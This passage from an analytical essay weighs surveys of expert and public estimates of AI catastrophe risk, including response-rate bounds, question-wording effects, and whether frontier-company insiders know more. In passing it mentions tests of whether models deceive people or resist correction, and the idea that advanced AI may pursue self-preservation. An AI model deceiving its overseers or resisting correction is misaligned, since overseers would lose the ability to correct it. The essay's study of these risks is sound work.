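The public's pessimism about AI may have little to do with extinction. Americans in the CBS News poll were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried that it would take jobs. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI has good reason to tell Pew that it will harm the country, even if she has never thought about superintelligence. The public is more worried than the researchers on Pew's measure, but that measure doesn't isolate the kind of harm Hubinger warned about.

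Extinction is not most researchers' main concern either. In a 2024 AI Impacts survey about the next thirty years, 83 percent of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 77 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question, according to Portfolio.

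These results rank worries, so they are more comparable to the Oregon study than p(doom) is. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance over a century may still be more concerned about deepfakes, which she can already see and thinks nearly certain. Researchers are not particularly alarmed about extinction if judged by what they mention first, but many are if judged by the probabilities they give when asked directly.

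### One question for several groups

The cleanest comparisons come from studies in which different groups answer the same question in the same form. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants were 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. They first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams over the following months and could revise their forecasts.

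The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates for AI as the cause, by 2100:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts rated catastrophe about six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely. The groups still disagreed after months of argument. Unlike ESPAI, the XPT separated extinction from disempowerment and set a deadline, and even the AI experts then put the chance of extinction at only 3 percent. That is a reason to suspect that much of the 10 percent in ESPAI reflects outcomes other than everyone dying, although the two studies had different participants.

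Superforecasters are outsiders to AI, but they are far from typical members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists and people from AI companies. In May and June 2026, all three groups estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public.

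On this measure the experts are more worried than the public. They most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. But 50 deaths is fewer than many plane crashes cause, so the forecasts don't show whether the public also considers the end of humanity less likely than the experts do.

Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this smaller event, though in the XPT they had been much less worried than experts about catastrophe and extinction. The studies were four years apart and had different participants, but the pattern makes sense if both groups expect AI to cause serious accidents and disagree about whether those accidents could grow to threaten everyone.

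The public's figure is probably lower partly because the public expects AI to advance more slowly. In an earlier LEAP survey, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at least 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public not until 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. People who expect weaker AI should expect it to do less damage, but they might fear superintelligence as much as experts do if they thought someone was about to build it.

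LEAP's 35 percent also makes YouGov's result harder to take literally. An event that kills 50 people is far easier to cause than one that destroys humanity, so anyone who gives the first a 35 percent chance should give the second a much lower one. Yet more than half of the YouGov sample called the destruction of humanity somewhat or very likely. Perhaps many of them use "somewhat likely" for quite small probabilities or were thinking of a time after 2050, or the two samples may differ. None of these explanations supports the headline reading that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity.

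### How experts judge a larger catastrophe

The experts in LEAP also estimated, for two scenarios, the risk of AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, the same threshold as in the XPT. In the slow scenario, AI by 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
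|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For both later dates, the median estimate is five times as high if progress is rapid. An expert who accepted both 2100 estimates and thought the two futures equally likely would put the overall risk at 6 percent. A colleague who accepted the same estimates but thought rapid progress almost certain would put it at nearly 10 percent. Different forecasts of progress can therefore explain a good part of the disagreement about p(doom), both among insiders and between insiders and the public.

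The table also shows how unusual Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is. The median LEAP expert, told to assume rapid progress, estimated a 5 percent chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050. That outcome is much milder than extinction, and the forecast allows about fourteen more years for it to happen. Under the same assumption, the median expert still attributed about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI, and the rest to nuclear war, natural pandemics and other causes.

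Another 10 percent figure, which refers to something different, comes from a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. According to NDTV, the 272 participants estimated a 10 percent chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses within five years.

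The word "or" matters here because a $100 billion loss is much easier to reach than a million deaths. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025 alone. LEAP's smaller harm event has the same financial threshold, and its experts gave such an event about a one in four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened by 2050 at all. A quarter of 62 percent is roughly 16 percent, not far from the MIT figure. Most of that 10 percent may therefore concern very expensive failures, and it lends little support to estimates of extinction risk.

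The MIT experts also chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that no area won a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems themselves drew 21.6 percent. Like the published researchers, the MIT experts mostly worry about what people will do with AI in the next few years.

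### Published researchers, safety specialists and company staff

Whether published AI researchers as a group are more alarmed than the public depends on what "alarmed" means. They are more optimistic than the public about AI's overall effect, and fewer of them seem to want a slower pace. But many also give extinction or disempowerment a probability that would be startling in any other profession. It is unknown whether that probability is higher than the public's, because the large polls collected verbal answers instead of numerical probabilities and the Harvard audience was self-selected. LEAP suggests that it might be, but its expert panel is broader than this group and its comparison with the public concerns a far smaller disaster.

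The more recent surveys don't show that published researchers have become much more worried since December 2024. The share of Cybernews respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance was slightly below the 51 percent in ESPAI, though the Cybernews sample was small and the question was different. In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, that others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and that a third group declined to give an estimate because they thought too little was known.

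AI safety specialists are the group most plausibly more alarmed than the public. Leaders of the AI safety community usually give higher probabilities of catastrophe than published researchers do, which is unsurprising because they chose to work on the danger. But there is no matched comparison between them and the public, and the MIT study shows that experts on AI risk more broadly are often thinking about cyberattacks and concentrated power.

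There is no representative survey of staff at frontier companies, the group that would contrast most sharply with earlier experts. ESPAI probably includes too few of them, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because their companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. LEAP has company staff on its panel, but its published results combine their answers with those of its other experts. The remaining evidence consists of Palisade's twelve interviews and testimony from people such as Coxon and Hubinger. An anonymous survey of all employees at one frontier company, using LEAP's questions, would provide better evidence about this group than more resignation letters would.

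## What survey response rates and question wording do to the numbers

ESPAI's median of 10 percent comes from about a tenth of the invited researchers, who answered one version of the question. Most of the invited researchers didn't reply to the survey, and those who did gave different figures when the wording changed slightly. Either the low response rate or the choice of wording could make AI researchers look more alarmed than they are.

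### How ESPAI finds and questions researchers

AI Impacts invites people because they have published, regardless of their opinions or fame. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 92 percent of them, announced the survey, and sent each author a private link and several reminders.

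The survey team also tested whether payment raised the response rate. They offered $50 to a random 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. The first group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the money to everyone. Payment attracts people who don't care about the subject, whom a survey of unpaid volunteers tends to miss.

According to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People who opened the survey could see only three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95 percent reached the end, so very few can have quit when extinction came up.

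The invitation doesn't fully disguise the survey, because it links to earlier rounds and some researchers know AI Impacts by name. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in response, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

To keep the survey short, the software shows each respondent a random selection of questions. Some questions therefore have few answers, which some critics have mistaken for a sign that people skipped them. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Random selection also lets researchers measure the effect of wording. If two random groups read different versions of a question and give clearly different answers, the wording is the likely reason.

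For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10 percent, according to Portfolio. After it removed responses from people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. If the same share of nonrespondents had been invited by mistake, the response rate among the intended researchers was also about 10 percent.

### What a 10 percent response rate allows

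Of the researchers who responded in 2024, 51 percent gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. Let *q* be the share of nonrespondents who would have done the same. The share among all invited researchers is then

0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × *q*.

The result is about 5 percent if *q* is 0 and about 95 percent if *q* is 1. These are worst-case bounds. Without some assumption about the people who did not respond, the survey rules out only shares outside that range. A larger survey with the same response rate, such as one with 20,000 replies to 200,000 invitations, would have the same bounds.

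Grace defends ESPAI's response rates as ordinary, citing an analysis of 199 surveys. The median rate in that analysis was 26 percent, but it implied a rate of around 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This fairly answers the charge that AI Impacts was careless, but a response rate being typical doesn't narrow the bounds.

Nonrespondents surely don't all agree with one another, so it is more useful to ask how strongly a researcher's opinion would have to affect whether she responds. In the table below, "worried" researchers are those who would give at least a 10 percent chance. In every row, the overall response rate is 10 percent and 51 percent of respondents are worried.

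| Response rate among worried researchers | Response rate among the rest | True share of worried researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 51% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 34% |
| 30% | 6% | 17% |
| 54% | 5.4% | 9% |

The true share could be below a tenth only if worried researchers were about ten times as likely to respond as their colleagues, and more than half of the worried researchers took part. A twofold difference is much more plausible and would put the true share at about a third. If the less worried researchers were instead twice as likely to respond, the true share would be 68 percent.

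### Evidence about the people who did not respond

In 2023 AI Impacts looked up demographic details for a large number of nonrespondents, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Women were an exception, responding at about 66 percent of the overall rate, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't change the total much. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia responded at 84 percent of the overall rate and gave higher median estimates of the risk, so estimates from a perfectly balanced sample might have been slightly higher.

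If being worried affected people's likelihood of responding about as much as being a man did, correcting for it would lower the 51 percent in the 2024 round to roughly 40 percent. But the effect of worry could be larger.

Matching people on demographics can correct for bias that comes from age, sex or education, but it still requires assuming that respondents and nonrespondents from the same group hold the same opinions. Nobody has observed the nonrespondents' opinions. A demographic comparison would treat two men of the same age who studied at the same university and publish in the same field as interchangeable. But one might think talk of extinction is nonsense, recognise the senders and delete the email, while the other thinks the subject is important and responds.

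Grace has a better argument, based on respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median in 2023 was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey because they fear it. Only 10.3 percent of respondents called the subject a particular interest, and Grace treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety specialists. I find this convincing evidence that safety specialists did not produce the 5 percent median. But the fact that people who had barely considered the question gave the same median is also a reason to give that number little weight as evidence about the danger itself.

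The argument doesn't cover people who have thought about extinction risk, rejected it and refuse to take part, as Dietterich did. In 2024 Grace gave nonrespondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded. Only twelve did, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. This tiny poll suggests that about 10 percent of nonrespondents could have stayed out because of objections like these, though Grace thinks that unlikely.

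Suppose that 10 percent of nonrespondents are objectors who would all put the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent, and that the other nonrespondents think as the respondents do. The share of researchers who put it at 10 percent or more would then be 46 percent instead of 51. Because answers cluster on round numbers, that small change could halve the median. The response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024, while the median doubled, so a small change in who responded could account for some of the rise.

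Other surveys only partly test whether ESPAI attracted unusually worried people. Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers a similar question in work published in 2022, and the median answer was 2 percent, less than half of ESPAI's figure at the time. But their wording also differed, which could explain some or all of the gap.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed several groups, including the hundred most cited AI authors and the participants in a philosophy conference, many of whom were critical of claims that progress would be easy. Müller and Bostrom gave invitees unique links, which kept out people they had not invited. They then contacted a random selection of nonrespondents directly and pressed them to answer, but too few did to show what the rest thought.

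The same method could work with larger payments. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. AI Impacts could pick several hundred nonrespondents at random and offer each enough that few would refuse. Apart from sampling error, the gap between the worst-case bounds would shrink from 90 percentage points to 45 if half of them answered, and to 18 if four-fifths did.

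### Who never received an invitation

Even if everyone invited had responded, the results would describe only the people on the invitation list, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the list probably includes too few frontier company staff. Even a very knowledgeable researcher isn't invited if she has spent two years working on an unpublished model.

Adding company staff to ESPAI would probably raise its risk estimates, though the evidence is thin. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI progress would become explosive. People who expect explosive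 progress have more reason to fear losing control of it, so company staff may rate the risk higher. But 25 interviews can't show how much ESPAI's estimates would rise, and the interviewees were not a random sample.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises a different concern, that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People usually conclude that such surveys understate the risk, but they could also overstate it, because a researcher who expects AI to become extremely powerful may take extinction more seriously than one who expects it to stall.

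### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023 each respondent saw one of three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. Grace and colleagues reported these results:

| What causes extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
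| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The second row should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. A terrorist could also use an obedient AI to design a plague. Yet respondents gave the narrower event the higher figure, as they had in 2022. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted herself. Perhaps the phrase about losing control brought a specific story to mind, which can feel more likely than an outcome described without one.

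The hundred-year limit made little difference. Respondents may think any catastrophe would come this century. Or they may have a general sense of how dangerous AI is and give much the same number whatever deadline the question gives.

The difference is larger when people have to consider good outcomes too. The 2023 round repeated a 2016 question in which respondents assume that machines outperform humans at every task and divide 100 percent among five long-run effects. The median for the worst effect was again 5 percent, but the mean was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent in the first row of the table. If anything, the assumption should have raised the estimates, because it takes for granted the kind of AI that people fear.

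The medians are similar, as Grace and colleagues emphasise, but the difference between the means suggests that some of the very high estimates depend on asking about disaster alone. A respondent who writes 50 percent in an empty box might write less if she had to divide 100 percent between disaster and four other outcomes. Part of the difference could also come from people who think disempowerment is possible but would not call it extremely bad.

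Whether researchers appear to have become less worried over time also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate for the worst of the five effects fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the mean for the standard extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7 to 16.2 percent.

### The 56-year gap

Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will outperform people. In the 2024 round, the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio.

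These dates are 56 years apart and in the wrong order. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

The gap also appeared in earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they suggest several explanations. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of a job that might be among the last to be automated. Working through these examples may make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation", or imagine employers actually replacing people, although the question is only about whether machines could do the work. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science will continue without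 major disruption.

Forecasts also depend heavily on whether respondents are asked for a number of years or a probability. In 2023, some respondents gave the number of years until a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task, and the result was 17 years. Others gave the probability of this happening within fixed numbers of years, and their answers implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that a single date for the whole field also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

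ESPAI's standard extinction question has no deadline, so these problems don't directly affect its 10 percent figure. They matter more for an estimate like Hubinger's, which covers a decade and depends on when superintelligence arrives. Still, researchers' answers about nearly the same milestone can differ by half a century, so it is hard to believe that most of them had a settled probability of extinction in mind before they took the survey.

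### Percentages and odds

The largest format effect comes from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment with college graduates. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way (six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million).

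If AI researchers reacted the same way, their high estimates would shrink to almost nothing. Grace thinks this is unlikely. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001 percent and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered well above 5 percent, and it would be strange for someone to write 50 percent when they meant a tiny number. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once.

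Grace also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who haven't. If exposure to other unlikely events lowered people's estimates, she would expect the opposite. This is her weakest argument, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could explain their higher estimates.

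Her other arguments are good reasons to doubt that the effect would be nearly as large among researchers, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The experiment also changed both the examples and the form of the answer at once. The lightning example may have lowered the estimates too much, just as a box for percentages may raise them. We can't tell from the experiment which answers were closer to what people believed. AI Impacts already assigns questions at random, so it could easily give half of its next sample a "1 in X" box without mentioning lightning.

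The audience at the Harvard event chose from ranges of probability, and the median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* names this format as one possible reason the audience's estimates were so much higher than the researchers'. Someone with no idea may also choose the middle range because it sounds like "fifty-fifty", even though a 50 percent chance of extinction is a very strong claim.

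### Asking without a prompt

All these questions explicitly mention extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only about 3 percent named existential risk.

Only 4 percent of the people invited to this survey responded, according to Grace, who also criticises it for choosing its population by an opaque method and excluding about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She runs a competing survey, but a response rate that low is a serious weakness whoever reports it. At that rate, the worst-case bounds on the 3 percent figure run from about 0.1 to 96 percent. Anyone who dismisses ESPAI because of its response rate can't then rely on this survey to show that researchers aren't worried.

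Differences in the questions probably explain more of the contrast than nonresponse does. The open question counts only a person's main concern, while a list of options makes it easier to mention a danger. The MIT experts, for example, picked three risks from a list of 24, and 21.6 percent of them included dangerous capabilities in AI systems, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from random picks. ESPAI respondents could call any number of scenarios serious, and 46 percent were seriously concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

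*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the MIT experts' top concerns but twentieth when specialists rated the severity of each risk. One possible reason is that people could choose top concerns outside their own expertise, where they may have picked the risks that came to mind most easily.

A prompt can remind people of a fear they really have, or it can lead them to give a number for something they have hardly considered. Many ESPAI respondents had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines, so the second effect must account for some of their answers.

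### How much of the alarm measurement could explain

Who responds and how the question is worded could explain a good part of the high risk estimates. A modest response bias or a slightly different question could move the median from 10 to 5 percent, so its exact value is almost meaningless.

The large minority of worried researchers is harder to explain away. The 2023 question about five long-run effects produced the lowest share of worried answers, with 38 percent of respondents giving the worst effect at least a 10 percent chance. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the rest, about 23 percent of all invited researchers would still be worried. That share would fall to a few percent only if response bias were much stronger than the available checks suggest, or if asking for odds had a large effect, which nobody has tested on AI researchers.

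Differences between groups that answered the same question are also more reliable than each group's figures. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. If the question format inflated both groups' answers by the same factor, that ratio would not change. The format might have inflated the superforecasters' answers less, since they are used to working with probabilities, but the effect would have to be very large to explain an eightfold difference.

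None of these survey effects explains why Hubinger and Coxon are worried. They volunteered their warnings, and their experience is at frontier companies, whose staff ESPAI probably underrepresents.

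## Whether insiders know something others do not

When people who build AI say that it might kill everyone, the simplest explanation is that they have seen something other people have not. This argument from private knowledge has three premises:

1. Staff at frontier companies see evidence about advanced AI before other people do.
2. That evidence bears on whether a catastrophe will happen, not only on how capable AI is becoming.
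3. Their estimates of catastrophe are high because of that evidence.

An outsider who accepts all three should raise her own estimate, for the same reason that passengers worry when the cabin crew look frightened. But the argument works only if what AI insiders see is frightening. Toxicologists in industry knew more than the public about their employers' chemicals, and that knowledge did not make them more alarmed.

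### What insiders see first

The first premise is the most likely to be true. Company staff use models before release, read internal test results that are never published, and can see how much of the company's research its AI systems do. Field and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, so its staff knew roughly what the model could do half a year before the public did.

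Six months is short compared with the decade in Hubinger's forecast. If a six-month lead were the only difference between insiders and outsiders, then in about six months outsiders would be as worried as insiders are now.

Companies may lengthen the lead by not releasing some of their models. Twenty of the people Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons given for withholding the models were that a release would help competitors and that scarce computing power would be more useful in the company's own research.

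A good deal still became public in 2026. In May METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a result for a preview version of Anthropic's model Mythos. The model had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, twice the length of the previous best, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes two more disclosures, both by OpenAI. On the day Coxon made his warnings public, the company announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts in other areas of mathematics. Outsiders can read these results, but they can't see how often the same systems fail or what the next ones can do.

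### Company staff and academics

If inside evidence is alarming, company researchers should see the future differently from academics who have only the public evidence. The interviews by Field and colleagues are a rough test of this. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed: seven from frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others.

Most of the current company researchers saw steady improvement of existing methods as a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research. The academics were more divided. Several expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove, which fits their greater scepticism about explosive progress.

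One former company researcher attributed the difference to first-hand experience. People in the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and objections from those years that "just turned out to be false". That is a good reason to expect further progress, but academics can look up the same models and failed objections. Another researcher, still at a frontier company, said in an interview that, for planning, they simply assumed METR's published trend would continue.

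The four former company researchers had mixed views about the path. Four people can't settle much, but if they had seen overwhelming evidence inside the companies, it should still have convinced them after they left.

Company researchers and academics also work under different social pressures. Company researchers described leaders who encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, while one academic said that academics who raise it risk looking like crackpots. A professor who keeps quiet for that reason may know as much as anyone at OpenAI. Several interviewees added that believers tend to join the companies.

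The comparison is fragile. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. Claude, Anthropic's own model, sorted the transcripts into the categories used in the comparison, and the study did not measure how closely a second human reader would have agreed with the coding.

### From capability to catastrophe

For AI to cause a catastrophe, somebody has to build superintelligence, it has to have dangerous aims, and companies and governments have to fail to stop it in time. These steps depend on more than what AI can do, and insiders have less of an advantage in predicting each one than the one before.

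Klainerman, a mathematician, argues that recent AI systems don't come close to continually raising their own general intelligence without human help. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, and newer systems can rewrite parts of their own software, but he compares these feats to the work of chemists who can make many components of a cell but have never assembled a living one.

The distinction is sound, and it means that a mathematical proof does not by itself show that the world will end. The comparison with cells is less convincing, because chemists are trying to start life from nothing, whereas people are already doing AI research and companies could replace them a few at a time. The research might become dangerously fast while it still needed some of them.

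Insiders know more than outsiders about the second step, because they run the tests in which a model might deceive people or resist correction. But these tests cover only today's models, which Hubinger himself considers a low risk. Even insiders can only theorize about how a far more capable successor would behave.

On the third step, the interviewees were guessing like everyone else. In seven interviews, researchers suggested that governments might step in if companies kept powerful models to themselves, and one imagined an FBI raid. Training neural networks does not prepare a person to predict this. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long-term study in which political experts forecast worse than crude extrapolation did, and contrasts it with the regular long-run progress of fields such as computer hardware and solar energy. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper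 that draws on Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, warns that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. Even so, insiders' predictions about the next model deserve much more trust than their predictions about how governments will respond to it.

Insiders do know their own institutions, including whether their company has a plan and whether managers listen when a safety team objects. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence is an example. It bears on catastrophe more directly than any test score, but outsiders learned it too when he posted it.

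### Familiarity with safety research

Perhaps the relevant knowledge has always been public, and worried researchers have simply read more of it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

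Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks from AI overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion, though Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong.

The difference was larger for the belief that people can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves. Among respondents with good or fairly good knowledge of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed, compared with 41 percent of the others.

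It is unclear whether reading about safety makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth responded. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. Safety researchers made up only about 9 percent of respondents, but a small group that knows all the terms and takes the risk very seriously can produce much of a correlation this weak.

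Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Respondents' opinions changed little, and which text they read made no clear difference. A few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of familiarity, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

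The survey also didn't suggest that building AI reveals its dangers. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents rated how strongly they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than the rest. But the industry group had fewer than twenty people, who may not have worked at frontier companies, so it can't represent Hubinger's colleagues.

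### Who foresaw AI progress

The third premise is about why insiders hold their beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. But people who respond well to evidence about AI should also do well on forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned in 2022 to AI outcomes that later occurred. The first three rows concern scores on standard tests of AI systems.

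| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI progress surprised both the experts and the skilled generalists, but it surprised the experts less. This is decent evidence that people who know AI see its advances coming sooner.

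It could also reflect a habit of expecting progress in one's own field. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend.

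Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk from AI by 2100, so the results support neither Hubinger nor his critics.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much shorter time horizons. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which they judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The end of 2100 is about 27,000 days away. Long-range forecasting skill takes a long time to check, and some of the questions that Tetlock put to political specialists in 1988 and 1997 could not be fully answered until 2022.

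LEAP's experts have underestimated AI as well. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that 33 percent was only five problems out of 15 and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the advance was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

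The next spring, the experts' median forecast was that METR's 80 percent measure would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed. Anthropic's staff, who had the model first, could probably have made a better forecast. That would be private knowledge, but about capability, not catastrophe risk, and it stopped being private when METR published the result.

If experts keep underestimating AI, they may be underestimating its dangers too. But their errors also suggest that the typical expert has no private knowledge that helps them predict its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy specialists. If people in industry knew something important that the others did not, their forecasts should differ from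 those of the other groups.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may know something the panel doesn't, or they may be exaggerating. The panel's industry members agree with economists, but they don't all work at frontier companies, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

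Outsiders' forecasts of AI's impact have moved closer to experts'. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP participants twice predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed more than half of the gap between them. If the XPT's AI experts were much more afraid of catastrophe than its superforecasters because they knew more about AI progress, superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe risk should now be rising too.

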